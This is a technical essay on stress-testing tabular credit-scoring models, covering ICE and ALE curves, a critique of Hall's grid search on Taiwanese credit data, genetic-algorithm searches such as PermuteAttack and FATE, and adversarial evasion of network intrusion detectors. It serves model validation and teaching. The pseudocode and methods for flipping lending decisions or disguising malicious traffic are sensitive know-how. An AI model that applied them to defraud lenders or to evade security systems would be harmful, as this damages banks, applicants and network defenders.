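Lenders may train a model under monotonicity constraints, so that the predicted probability can move in only one direction as a given feature rises. Hall (2017) uses ICE and partial dependence plots to check that a default model satisfies these constraints. If a model does, the highest and lowest predictions on each curve are at its two ends. Two queries per feature, or 46 in total, are then enough to measure every swing, although locating the threshold crossing takes a few more.

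### Two invented scorers

Step 4 relies on the single-feature curves to suggest which features to combine. Whether they do depends on how the features work together in the model. Suppose a scorer uses only L, the number of months a customer is late, and P, the last payment in hundreds of euros. It computes the log-odds of default, the sum that the sigmoid function converts to a probability, as

$$s = -1 + 1.5\,[L \ge 2] + 1.1\,[P < 2].$$

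A second scorer starts from log-odds of 1 and subtracts 2 only if the customer meets both conditions:

$$s = 1 - 2\,[L < 2 \text{ and } P \ge 2].$$

The starting row is a customer who is two months late and last paid €100.

| Row | First scorer: log-odds | First scorer: probability | Second scorer: log-odds | Second scorer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2, P = 1 (start) | 1.6 | 0.832 | 1 | 0.731 |
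| L = 1, P = 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.731 |
| L = 2, P = 2 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.731 |
| L = 1, P = 2 | −1.0 | 0.269 | −1 | 0.269 |

On the first scorer, neither curve crosses 0.5, so a search that changed one feature at a time would find nothing. But both curves fall, and changing both features lowers the probability to 0.269. One can predict this result from the curves by adding the falls in log-odds. Changing L lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and changing P lowers them by 1.1, which together take them from 1.6 to −1. Adding the falls in probability instead gives 0.315, which is too high. It therefore makes sense to compare curves in log-odds when a model adds up contributions before applying the sigmoid, as boosted trees do.

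On the second scorer, the curves for L and P are both flat at 0.731. A tester who ranked this customer's features by their curves would put L and P last and never try the combination that changes the decision. Checking every pair of features would find it, but would take 25,300 queries for a table with 23 columns.

Drawing curves for other customers takes less computation. A customer who is also two months late but last paid €300 has the same predicted probability, 0.731, but their curve for L drops to 0.269 as soon as L falls below 2. Step 1 therefore uses several rows, and it helps to pool the features that matter for any of those rows before choosing combinations. This becomes less reliable as the number of conditions grows. If the drop depended on five conditions, only a row that already met four of them would have a curve that moved. A genetic algorithm can start from the rows whose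 curves move.

A customer who is less late and pays more should be a better risk, so both scorers respond sensibly and the altered row is not an adversarial example. The same arithmetic would apply to a combination that should make no difference.

### Curves that pass through impossible rows

Correlated columns limit ICE curves, as interactions do. Hall's data include each customer's monthly repayment status from April to September 2005. The ICE curve for September varies that month's status up to eight months late while keeping August's fixed. For a customer who paid on time in August, most of the curve covers statuses that are impossible.

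Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to ICE plots, partial dependence and permutation importance because all three can evaluate a model on unrealistic combinations of values. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when the values in one column are shuffled. If a medical table includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) makes the same objection, using retired children as an example, and proposes ways to restrict the shuffling.

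Such rows are a problem because the model has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended only on x₁, plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, on 200 rows, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended on x₁, as they should. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x₂.

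No training row has a high x₁ and a low x₂, so each tree in the forest covers this corner with a leaf that extends from a region with data. In some trees that leaf contains rows in which both features are high, and in others rows in which both are low. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so an ICE curve that starts at a row with two high values and lowers only x₂ will fall, although x₂ has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks trained on fresh samples of the same kind gave widely varying predictions in the empty corners. Linear models of the right form were unaffected.

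How much this extrapolation matters depends on why one draws the curve. Hooker and Mentch want to learn how a feature relates to the outcome, and for that purpose a curve through a region with no data is misleading. A tester wants to know what the model would predict for such a row, and the curve shows this correctly. Some rows are impossible, such as one describing a pregnant man, and a search that keeps finding them wastes queries. Rows that are only rare could still occur, and they are worth examining because the model is extrapolating there.

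The task is then to separate rare rows from impossible ones. Goldstein and colleagues recommend putting a dot on each curve at the row's real value. They trained a random forest on simulated data in which two features were never both positive. When they coloured the curves by the second feature, the curves of one colour had no dots across half of the plot, yet they kept rising there as if the pattern from elsewhere continued. In a model of Portuguese white wines, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines began to rise at high pH, again where there were no dots.

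The dots show where a stretch of the curve has no data, but they do not set a limit for a search. Hooker and Mentch suggest restricting each curve to values consistent with the rest of the row. In their simulation, they knew exactly how the features were related and kept each curve within two standard deviations of the value the other features implied. With real data, one has to estimate that relation. A rough substitute would be to find the few hundred rows most similar in the other columns and end the curve at the feature's lowest and highest values in those rows. Palar and colleagues leave the problem open and say their measure is unsuitable for correlated inputs.

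### Accumulated local effects

Another response is to give up long moves altogether. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), and published a journal version with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. The method replaces partial dependence with a curve that one builds from short steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals that each contain about the same number of rows.
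2. For each row in an interval, predict twice, once with the feature at the upper end of the interval and once with it at the lower end, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

Before the final shift, the value of the curve at z is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(z)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \left[ f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j}) \right],$$

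where k(z) is the interval that contains z, n with subscript k is the number of rows in interval k, and z with subscript k is its upper end. No row moves further than the width of its own interval, so the altered rows stay close to real ones.

The subtraction helps separate the effects of correlated features. Averaging the predictions for rows whose real value is near z is simpler and also avoids empty regions, but if x₂ rises with x₁, that average includes the effect of x₂. In Apley's example, y = x₁ + x₂², and 200 points lie close to the line x₂ = x₁. When a row's x₁ moves across an interval, the x₂² term is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving only the effect of x₁. Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves to these points. For low values of x₁, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it included predictions for a low x₁ with a high x₂, a combination that never occurred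 in the data. The ALE curve was close to the true effect.

ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per row instead of one for every grid value, which is 25 times fewer with 50 grid values. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses ALE with 20 intervals to plot the effect of each continuous feature on predicted risk.

However, an ALE curve has the same main weakness as partial dependence for guiding a search, because it is a single average for the whole table. The ALE curve for X₂ in Goldstein and colleagues' formula would also be flat, since about half of the differences in every interval are positive and half are negative. Apley regards ICE plots as a different kind of display, closer to a plot of interactions.

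A tester can still use the individual differences from step 2 before they are averaged. Each one measures how much the prediction for a real row changes when one feature changes slightly. Sorting them identifies the customers for whom a small change has a large effect. Computing them for 30,000 rows and 23 features takes 1.38 million queries. This method will miss any change of decision that needs a larger change or a change to a second feature.

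## What did an ICE-guided search find in a credit-default model?

Hall (2019), then at the software company H2O.ai, published his ICE-guided search as a notebook with the code, the data and every output, so readers can check the results. He found the clearest fault through a single ICE curve rather than the search. If a customer's latest repayment status is missing, the model treats it as the best possible status. Several of his other conclusions depend on how the code built or plotted the altered rows.

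### The data and the model

The data cover 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan from April to September 2005, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. Five of the 23 inputs are credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age. The other 18 are the repayment status, bill and amount paid for each of the six months. Amounts are in New Taiwan dollars (NT$).

The column PAY_0 contains the repayment status for September, the latest month. Hall (2020) explains the codes in a later notebook on debugging. A value of −2 means the customer did not use the card, −1 means they paid on time, and 0 means they carried part of the bill over to the next month (revolving credit). Positive values are the number of months of delay.

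Hall trained gradient-boosted trees with XGBoost on 20,946 customers and tested them on the other 9,054. The test AUC was 0.781, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Random guessing would give 0.5. Hall also used the test customers to decide when to stop adding trees, which inflates the AUC, but only slightly. It was already 0.7806 after half of the roughly 100 trees he kept.

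Hall constrained the model to be monotonic in every column, and took each direction from the sign of the column's correlation with default. For PAY_0 the correlation is 0.32, so the direction is clear. For the April bill it is −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero in 30,000 rows, so the direction is close to arbitrary. Monotonicity held in every test, which Hall lists as a finding, but XGBoost guarantees this by construction.

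### The curve for the latest repayment status

Hall set PAY_0 to the same value for all the test customers, averaged their predictions and losses, and repeated this for 26 values. The values included a missing value and ran up to 10, although the highest code in the data is 8. The loss is −ln p for a customer who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid, where p is the predicted probability of default. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 in both cases.

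| September status | Average prediction | Average loss, customers who repaid | Average loss, customers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −2 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −1 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 1.523 |
| 0 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 1.520 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.280 | 1.136 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.809 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.557 | 0.809 | 0.484 |

The first month of delay adds 9 percentage points and the second adds 30. Further delay adds almost nothing.

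Hall concluded that the model relies too heavily on PAY_0. He noted that among customers with very high PAY_0 codes, about as many repaid as defaulted. Yet when he gave every customer a high code, the loss became large for those who had repaid.

That loss rises only because each customer keeps their original outcome. A customer who repaid after a good September might well have defaulted after falling two months behind. If about half of the very late customers do default, an average prediction of 0.557 is roughly right. A fairer test would compare predictions with outcomes among customers who were actually two months late.

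The jump also appears in another model, which Hall trained for the debugging notebook with different software, no monotonicity constraints and only real repayment codes. Changing the safest customer's September status from revolving credit to a two-month delay raised the predicted probability from 0.038 to 0.589. Changing the riskiest customer's status from three months late to paid on time lowered it from 0.907 to 0.672. Both models therefore depend strongly on this column, but neither experiment shows that they depend on it too much.

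### Choosing a customer and four columns

Hall drew ICE curves of PAY_0 for eleven test customers, who had the lowest prediction, the highest, and those at each decile in between. The prediction varied most for the customer at the 90th percentile, a 24-year-old woman with a credit limit of NT$40,000. She was two months late in September, had a status of 0 in each of the five months before, and later defaulted. Her predicted probability of default was 0.595.

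Her prediction would have been 0.151 with a September status of −2 and 0.163 with a status of −1. The second value lies between the predictions for the customers at the 50th and 60th percentiles when their status is also −1. Her September status is therefore the only reason she ranks so high, and it is also why her curve moves so far.

This jump from August to September occurs in real data, although it should be impossible by the documented meaning of the codes. In a notebook on security, Hall (2020) randomly draws eight other defaulters with this combination from the same data. A feature constraint based only on the documentation would reject real customers, so any such rule is worth testing on the real rows first.

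Hall used Shapley values to choose the columns for the search. A feature's Shapley value for one customer is the average amount it adds to the prediction across all possible orders of revealing the features. Suppose the average prediction is 0.20. Knowing only a customer's repayment status raises it to 0.50, knowing only the last payment raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. The status adds 0.30 if it is revealed first and 0.40 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The payment adds 0.10 if first and 0.20 if second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between this customer's prediction and the average.

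Hall searched over the four columns with the widest spread of Shapley values in the test data: the repayment statuses for September and July, and the payments in September and August. He drew ICE curves only for these columns and age, so he used the curves to choose the starting row but not the columns. Because Shapley values come from real rows, a column that matters only in unusual combinations will tend to rank low.

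### The 10,000 combinations

The program takes ten evenly spaced values for each of the four columns, from 10% below the lowest value in the test data to 10% above the highest. It puts every combination into the customer's row and leaves the other 19 columns unchanged.

This is a grid search, not a genetic algorithm, and Hall calls it brute force. The program does not select, recombine or mutate rows. It builds all 10,000 before getting any predictions from the model, so no result can influence which row it tries next.

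| Row | September status | July status | September payment (NT$) | August payment (NT$) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting row | 2 | 0 | 1,326 | 1,355 | 0.595 |
| One of the lowest | −2.2 | −2.2 | 634,199 | 735,360 | 0.027 |
| One of the highest | 6.27 | 8.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.609 |

The prediction could fall a long way but hardly rise. A customer who is more than six months behind and pays nothing scores only 1.4 percentage points above the starting row. Changing the September status alone lowers the prediction from 0.595 to 0.151, and changing the other three columns as well lowers it to 0.027. The second drop is much smaller in probability, but the two are similar in log-odds, at 2.1 and 1.9.

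Hall concluded from plots of the results that even large payments don't reduce the predicted risk when a customer is very late. He thought this was because the training data lacked such combinations, and argued that someone whose payment exceeds their credit limit cannot technically default. He also concluded that low payments alone can lead to a high predicted risk, which might give an attacker a subtle way to get someone else refused credit. Hall and Burt illustrated their article on debugging with a plot of this pattern.

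The plots don't support the second conclusion. For each pair of payments, the code plots the *highest* prediction over all values of the two status columns. The point where both payments are zero therefore shows 0.609, which comes from a customer who is also at least five months late. To isolate the effect of the payments, the plot would have to hold both statuses at their real values. The starting row suggests that the effect is small for a late customer, because its payments are already modest and its prediction is 0.595.

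### What the grid covered

The ten values for each repayment status are −2.2, −0.99, 0.22, 1.43, 2.64, 3.85, 5.06, 6.27, 7.48 and 8.69, none of which is a real code. This does little harm in a tree model, because the thresholds lie between the values in the training data. A status of −2.2 takes the same branches as −2, so replacing −2.2 with −2 in the lowest-scoring rows would still give a score of 0.027.

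However, the grid skips code 2, a two-month delay, because the model treats 1.43 as 1 and 2.64 as 3. This makes almost no difference for PAY_0, where 2 and 3 give nearly the same prediction, but in another column the search could miss a spike.

The payments are a bigger problem. Three quarters of all customers paid NT$5,006 or less in September, but the lowest two values in the grid for that month are zero and NT$105,700. For August, they are zero and NT$147,072. Every non-zero payment in the search is therefore more than twice this customer's credit limit, and 9,900 of the 10,000 combinations include at least one such payment.

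As a result, we can't learn anything about ordinary payments from the search. Hall's conclusion about large payments correctly describes the model, but it is based on rows in which a customer with a bill of NT$19,012 pays at least NT$105,700. Evenly spaced values work badly for any column in which most entries are small and a few are huge. If Hall had used percentiles of the real payments instead, the same number of queries would have covered the range of most customers' payments.

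The lowest predictions are also not clearly wrong. If the altered row is a true record of a different customer, who pays off NT$634,000 and has no overdue bill, 0.027 is a sensible prediction. If it is a false record of the same customer, the prediction is badly wrong, but a payment of almost sixteen times her credit limit would be easy to notice.

### Searching by error

Hall ran the same search on a second customer to study the model's mistakes. He chose a 32-year-old man at the 80th percentile of loss, who was one month late in September and two months late in each of the five months before. The model gave him a 0.584 probability of default, and he defaulted. That prediction is correct at a threshold of 0.5, and his loss of 0.537 is lower than the 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5. A customer with a loss above 0.693 would have been a better starting point.

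This time Hall looked for the combinations with the smallest loss. The program keeps the old label of "default" for every altered row, so the loss is always −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of default, and the smallest loss goes with the highest p. The second search therefore repeats the first one with a different customer. Hall reports that it largely confirmed the earlier results. He also found it interesting that a good September status with a high August payment gave the largest loss, but a low predicted probability of default is reasonable for those rows.

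The same point applies to the losses in the first search. Its lowest-scoring rows have a loss of 3.618, compared with 0.519 for the starting row, but that is a large error only if a customer with those payments would still have defaulted.

### Searching over age, sex, education and marital status

A third search changed only demographic columns, to see whether some groups might get worse predictions. Hall notes that US lenders would not normally use these columns in a credit model and that he included them only as an example.

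The notebook displays customer 7411 as the starting row and describes him as a relatively young married man with a graduate education, but the row is for a 52-year-old man whose education code means university. The code runs the search on a different customer, 6219, whose row the notebook never shows. The description may be of customer 6219, but a reader cannot tell which values the search started from.

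Hall found that education made little difference and that no combination of the four columns moved the prediction as much as the repayment columns did. He also warned that the model would predict more risk if the bank's customers became older, more often male or more often married. The constraints had fixed those directions in advance, so the search could only measure how large the differences were. All else being equal, the model cannot predict a higher probability of default for a woman than for a man, for a single customer than for a married one, or for a younger customer than for an older one.

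Most of the queries were also redundant. The ten values for sex run from 0.9 to about 2.2, but the model treats each as either 1 or 2. With seven education codes, four marital codes, two sexes and ten ages, the 10,000 rows represent at most 560 different customers.

### A million random rows

A random attack feeds a model random data to find problems that a search based on the tester's existing knowledge might miss. Hall generated a million rows, drawing each column's values from a range about a third wider than in the test data. He made a second version with 15% of the values missing, although he labeled it 33% in his plot.

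A fault in the code defeats most of this purpose. The program resets the random-number generator to the same seed before filling each column, so every column gets the same sequence of numbers, scaled to that column's range. The first row, for example, has an age of 93.7, a credit limit of NT$1.24 million and a status of 9.7 in all six months. In the third row, every value is near the low end of its range.

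All one million complete rows lie on one straight line in 23-dimensional space. None of them combines a low credit limit with a large bill, or a late payment in one month with an on-time payment in another. The test works like a single ICE curve along which all the columns rise together. Setting the random seed before the loop instead of inside it would fix this.

The version with missing values tries a wider variety of rows because the program picks the missing values separately for each column. The model's predictions for these rows range from 0.001 to 0.994. Hall concluded that an attacker could use them to produce almost any score, but the rows at both extremes have many missing values, so they are useful only if the bank accepts incomplete records.

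### Missing values

The missing-value result does not depend on the grid, the plots or the random rows. The training data contained no missing values, but XGBoost still has to send a missing value down one branch at each comparison. On all eleven ICE curves, and in the average, a missing September status gives exactly the same prediction as −2. This suggests that a missing value always takes the branch for low numbers, as if it were the smallest value in the column.

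The random rows fit this explanation. A low repayment status is a good sign, so missing statuses should lower the predicted risk. One row has a status of more than five months late in June and none for any other month, and its prediction is 0.001. Two complete rows with statuses of 4.9 and 9.7 throughout score about 0.50. The constraints make low credit limits, bills and payments a bad sign, so missing values there should raise the predicted risk. When the program removed two bill amounts from the first random row, the prediction rose from 0.50 to 0.70. This mechanism would explain why Hall saw missing values raise the predictions in some ranges and lower them in others.

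For the customer from the first search, deleting the September status alone lowers the prediction from 0.595 to 0.151. This is the best adversarial example in the notebook under the strict definition. The deletion changes neither her finances nor her outcome, and she did default. With a threshold of 0.5, it would change the lending decision from refusal to approval, and finding it takes one query.

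How much this matters depends on whether the bank's system would score a record with a missing value. An applicant could not easily cause one, because the bank records repayment status itself, but a broken data feed could. The AUC does not reveal the problem, because the test customers have no missing values either. *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance*, a chapter of a later O'Reilly book by Hall and two co-authors, opens with the general point that AUC reveals almost nothing about security weaknesses.

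### The flat stretch above two months

The PAY_0 curve is also still nearly flat between delays of two and ten months, where the average prediction rises by only 0.0001. Hall points out that few real customers have values above 2. The constraint prevents the prediction from falling there, and the trees have little data from which to learn an increase, so the model mostly applies what it learned from customers who were two months late.

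Hall considered this reasonable, but suggested that a bank could pass such customers to a case worker or a simpler rule. He also said that repayment and default were about equally common at the highest codes, which suggests that 0.557 is not far off on average. But there are too few outcomes to tell whether someone eight months behind is really no riskier than someone two months behind. The curve identifies a region where the model's predictions rest on little evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

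### Later versions of the method

Hall has presented this kind of search mainly to practitioners. In a conference tutorial, he called sensitivity analysis perhaps the most important way to validate a model, because predictions can change drastically outside the range of the training data. He later taught at George Washington University, where the course outline has separate lectures on security and debugging.

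The security notebook turns the search into an attack by an outsider who has never seen the bank's data. The attacker guesses how ten of the columns are distributed and simulates 10,000 customers. The attacker then draws partial dependence and ICE curves for all ten columns, using only the model's predictions. In 2019, Hall drew curves for only two columns. The attacker again picks the customer at the 90th percentile and runs nested loops over four columns: the September and August statuses, the credit limit and the September payment.

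Judging by its row numbers, the output covers roughly 170,000 combinations, with predictions from 0.127 to 0.650. The attacker's guesses were poor. The simulated September payments average NT$80,000, against NT$5,664 in the real data, and the three lowest-scoring rows have credit limits above NT$2.5 million, although no real customer's limit exceeds NT$1 million. The search still found rows on both sides of 0.5 because it needs only the model's predictions. This does not show that a bank would accept an application with such figures.

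The number of queries is less realistic. With about 20 values per column, computing partial dependence for 10,000 simulated customers takes around two million queries before the search starts. An attacker who drew only the ICE curves for the eleven customers in the notebook would need about 2,200.

In the debugging notebook, Hall makes four changes by hand, two to PAY_0 and two to sex, rather than running a search. He calls this "woefully inadequate" for a real model and recommends automated tests across many columns, combinations and rows instead, but does not say which algorithm should choose them.

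Hall, Curtis and Pandey returned to the subject in O'Reilly's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023). The introduction to chapter 11, *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, describes adversarial example attacks on two models of tabular data, an ordinary XGBoost model and a model with constraints and strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme leaf values). The second model is included so that readers can see whether these measures are an adequate defence.

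Neither of the 2020 notebooks contains a genetic algorithm, and the chapter's introduction names no search algorithm for its attacks.

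## How does a genetic algorithm find an adversarial row?

Unlike Hall's grid search, a genetic algorithm uses the predictions for one batch of altered rows to choose the next batch. It keeps a population of candidate rows, gives each a fitness score, and breeds new candidates mostly from the better ones. It is a black-box search, so it also works on trees. *Evolutionary generation of adversarial examples for deep and shallow machine learning models* (2016) was an early use of this method and found that some models, including support vector machines with a radial kernel, were fairly hard to fool.

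### The steps for a table

1. **Encode the row.** A candidate is a list with one entry per column. A category takes up one entry. If the model uses one-hot encoding, the program converts the entry for each query.
2. **Create the first population.** The program copies the starting row, say, 50 times and changes a few random entries in all but one of the copies.
3. **Score each candidate.** This takes one query per candidate.
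4. **Select parents.** The program draws pairs of candidates at random, with fitter ones more likely to come up.
5. **Cross them over.** For each column, the child takes the value of one parent or the other.
6. **Mutate the child.** The right change depends on the type of column. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, add a random amount to a number, draw another valid code for a category and flip a yes-or-no value. They also reset a few entries to their starting values, so that changes don't pile up. Whole-number columns need rounding as well.
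7. **Keep the best candidate.** It goes into the next generation unaltered, since crossover and mutation could otherwise destroy it.
8. **Stop.** The search ends when a candidate crosses the decision threshold, when fitness has stopped improving, or after a set number of generations. A tester who wants more than one faulty row can let it run on and save every row that crosses.

The fitness has to reward a change in the prediction and penalise large alterations. For an applicant whom the bank refuses, one suitable formula is

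$$F(x') = f(x) - f(x') - a\,k(x, x') - b\,d(x, x'),$$

where f is the predicted probability of default, k is the number of changed columns, and a and b are weights that the tester chooses. For an applicant whom the bank accepts, the first two terms swap places. The distance d has to cope with columns in different units, and the Gower distance does this by averaging over the p columns:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta_j.$$

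For a numerical column, δ is the size of the change divided by the column's range in the data. For a categorical column, δ is 1 if the code has changed and 0 otherwise.

In pseudocode, the whole search is short:

```
population = [start] + [mutate(start), 49 times]

repeat for up to 40 generations:
    for each row in population:
        p = model(row)                      # one query
        fitness = model(start) - p
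                  - a * changed_columns(row)
                  - b * gower_distance(row)

    if any row has p < threshold:
        return the fittest of those rows

    next = [fittest row]                    # keep the best
    until next holds 50 rows:
        draw two parents, fitter rows more often
        child = for each column, the value of either parent
        add mutate(child) to next
    population = next
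```

### One generation on the invented scorer

The first of the two invented scorers adds one amount to the log-odds if the customer is at least two months late and another if their last payment was under €200. The customer in the starting row is two months late (L = 2) and last paid €100 (P = 1), and their predicted probability of default is 0.832. Suppose the population has only four rows, the weights are a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, months late ranges from 0 to 8, and the last payment ranges from €0 to €1,000.

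| Row | L | P | Predicted probability | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting row | 2 | 1 | 0.832 | 0 | 5% |
| Mutant A | 1 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.251 | 67% |
| Mutant B | 2 | 3 | 0.622 | 0.150 | 24% |
| Mutant C | 3 | 1 | 0.832 | −0.056 | 3% |

The last column comes from the softmax rule, which makes each row's chance proportional to exp(F/τ), where τ is the temperature, here 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances would be much more even, with 34% for A and 28% for B.

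No row in the table crosses the threshold of 0.5. But if the program draws A and B as parents, their child may take L from A and P from B. That child is one month late with a payment of €300. Its predicted probability is 0.269 and its fitness is 0.447, so the search has succeeded even though no single mutation made both changes.

The program picks A and B together as parents about a third of the time. A quarter of their children get both changes, and another quarter get neither, which makes them copies of the starting row. Any one child therefore has about an 8% chance of getting both changes. With 49 children from the same mix of parents, the chance that at least one has both is 98%, ignoring mutation.

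### When partial changes don't move the prediction

With the second scorer, the predicted risk falls only if the customer is less than two months late *and* paid at least €200. The starting row and all three mutants have a predicted probability of 0.731. The mutants' fitness is −0.056 or −0.060, while the starting row's is 0, so selection favours the starting row. A row with both changes would have a fitness of 0.346, but selection does not guide the search towards it.

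Until a candidate meets both conditions, the algorithm searches at random. A random search can still succeed when the fault depends on two columns. Suppose that each candidate changes two random columns out of 23, and that half of the possible values in each of the right columns would work. One candidate in 1,012 then crosses the threshold, and 2,000 candidates have an 86% chance of including one. If the fault depended on four columns in the same way, one four-column change in 141,680 would work, and 2,000 candidates would have a 1.4% chance of including one.

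Crossover is useful when parts of a combination already change the prediction a little. This is often true of boosted trees, because they add up many small contributions, but the sigmoid can make the resulting change in probability very small. A fall in log-odds from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, and the penalty for a changed column could easily outweigh that. Measuring fitness in log-odds would make the improvement easier to see.

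### What the search costs

A genetic algorithm with 50 candidates and 40 generations queries the model at most 2,000 times. Drawing every ICE curve for one row of the credit-card data takes 230 queries. Hall's grid over four columns took 10,000, and a grid for every pair of columns would take 25,300. The genetic algorithm can change any of the 23 columns in any combination, but it tries only a tiny share of the combinations and can miss a fault that a grid would find. Two runs with different random numbers may also return different rows, so a failed run is weak evidence that no adversarial row exists.

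A tester usually wants to start from many customers, and running the search on 400 rows takes up to 800,000 queries.

### PermuteAttack

GenAttack (Alzantot et al., 2018) fools image classifiers using a genetic algorithm that mutates images by adding small amounts of noise. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) adapts it for credit scoring. Hashemi and Fathi worked at Borealis AI and the Royal Bank of Canada, and wanted to validate and explain a bank's models rather than attack them.

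PermuteAttack mutates a row by replacing a value with one from the same column of the training data, because adding noise makes little sense for a code such as housing type. Every new value is therefore one that a real customer had, and common values come up more often than rare ones. The algorithm also records how much the prediction moved when each column changed in the previous generation, and mutates the more influential columns more often. This substitutes for drawing ICE curves and takes little computation, because it uses predictions that the search has already made.

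Its fitness formula resembles the one above:

$$F(x') = \lVert f_c(x') - f_c(x) \rVert_2 - \rho_0 \lVert x - x' \rVert_0 - \rho_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert_2.$$

Here f_c is the predicted probability of the target class, the term after ρ₀ counts the changed columns, and the last term is the straight-line distance. Hashemi and Fathi set ρ₀ to 0.6 and ρ₁ to 0.2, and multiplied both by 0.96 whenever a generation failed to change the prediction.

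As printed, the formula has two weaknesses. The first term measures the size of the change in probability but ignores its direction. For a customer with a 0.63 probability of default, a rise to 0.90 would score higher than a fall to 0.46, although only the fall changes the decision. The distance is also unscaled, so in raw units a change of 1,000 in the loan amount would lower the fitness by 200 points. The lack of scaling may be why all six altered rows that Hashemi and Fathi print differ from the originals only in categorical columns.

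They tested the method on one dataset, German Credit, with 600 rows for training and 400 for testing. The model was a random forest of ten trees. PermuteAttack changed the predicted class of all 400 test rows, and altered 2.35 of the 20 columns on average. Four of the printed examples give an idea of the results:

| Original probability of default | Changes | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Loan purpose from domestic appliances to new car; property from savings or life insurance to unknown | 0.59 |
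| 0.13 | Housing from owned to free; job from unskilled to skilled; time in job from 1–4 years to under a year | 0.60 |
| 0.63 | Savings from under to over 100 German marks | 0.46 |
| 0.63 | Guarantor added | 0.47 |

The last two changes ought to lower the risk, so they are useful advice for the customer, not signs of a fault. The second example is harder to judge. A new job is riskier than an old one, but a credit expert would have to decide whether that risk outweighs the benefit of a better job. A 100% success rate on a small forest shows that the search works, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

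In a more informative experiment, Hashemi and Fathi let the search change only three sensitive columns: age, a column that combines sex and marital status, and whether the customer was a foreign worker. The search still changed the prediction for 105 of the 400 customers, or 26%. A bank would want few decisions to depend on these columns, and Hashemi and Fathi took the result as a sign of possible discrimination. In another run, they barred the search from changing the three columns with the highest Shapley values, and the average number of changes rose to 3.7.

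Drawing each value from real data doesn't make the combination realistic, so they added a correction:

1. Divide each continuous column into about five bins with equal numbers of rows.
2. To change one column, find the training rows that fall into the same bins, or have the same codes, in all the other columns, and take the new value from one of those.
3. To change several columns, update them one at a time in this way and repeat for five rounds. This is Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing several related values when one only knows how each depends on the rest.
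4. In crossover, choose the permitted value closest to the one that the other parent would have supplied.

To check whether Gibbs sampling made the altered rows more realistic, Hashemi and Fathi trained another model to tell real rows from altered ones. This detector missed 12% of the altered test rows without Gibbs sampling and 49% with it. That is a large improvement, but the detector was trained on only a few hundred rows, and a better one might catch more. The paper gives a single success rate, so it is not clear whether the rows made with Gibbs sampling also fooled the forest every time. With 600 training rows, few customers can match in 19 other columns, so the search may have had few values to choose from.

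### FATE and the one-parent search

On a tree model, most random changes to a number don't affect the output, because the number stays within the same box. *FATE* (Bilstra, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, avoids this by reading the split points from the trees and moving values to them. In the two-tree loan model, the only split in income is at €30,000. A random mutation might raise an applicant's income from €28,000 to €74,000, while one that uses the split points would try €30,000, which has the same effect with a much smaller change.

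An outsider can't read the trees but could estimate some split points from the jumps in ICE curves. FATE also uses training rows to create its first candidates and keeps track of which changes have worked.

Bilstra's original idea was to use a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs in software by running it on huge numbers of mutated inputs. Many fuzzers are guided by coverage, meaning they save an input for further mutation if it reaches code that no earlier input had reached. FATE translates a tree ensemble into C++ code, turning every split into an if-statement, and runs a fuzzer on the result. On data other than images, its adversarial examples were within one percentage point of those from Zhang and colleagues' leaf-swapping search.

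The good results came from the mutations, not the fuzzer. When Bilstra removed the fuzzer and ran the same mutations in a one-parent search, the results improved, and on some datasets they were better than those of Zhang and colleagues. A one-parent search, or (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, starts with a single row, makes one altered copy, keeps the better of the two, and repeats.

A likely reason is that coverage rewards a row for reaching a new branch in one tree, even though that row may be no closer to changing the prediction and may be further from the starting row. The result also shows that crossover isn't essential if the mutations are good enough. On the first invented scorer, a one-parent search would move to L = 1, because that lowers the probability to 0.525, and would then need only a change in P. Each change helps on its own, so the search doesn't need to combine two parents.

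### How much better is it than random changes?

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a genetic algorithm with three other ways to make classifiers label malicious network traffic as normal. They started from the malicious test records in two public datasets, 12,828 in NSL-KDD and 45,328 in the newer UNSW-NB15.

An attacker can't change every column without breaking the attack, so the researchers allowed changes to only 29 columns in the first dataset and 23 in the second, counted after one-hot encoding. The values in many of these columns could only increase, since an attacker can pad a message with empty data but can't safely cut it. The genetic algorithm set the other columns aside and put them back before each query.

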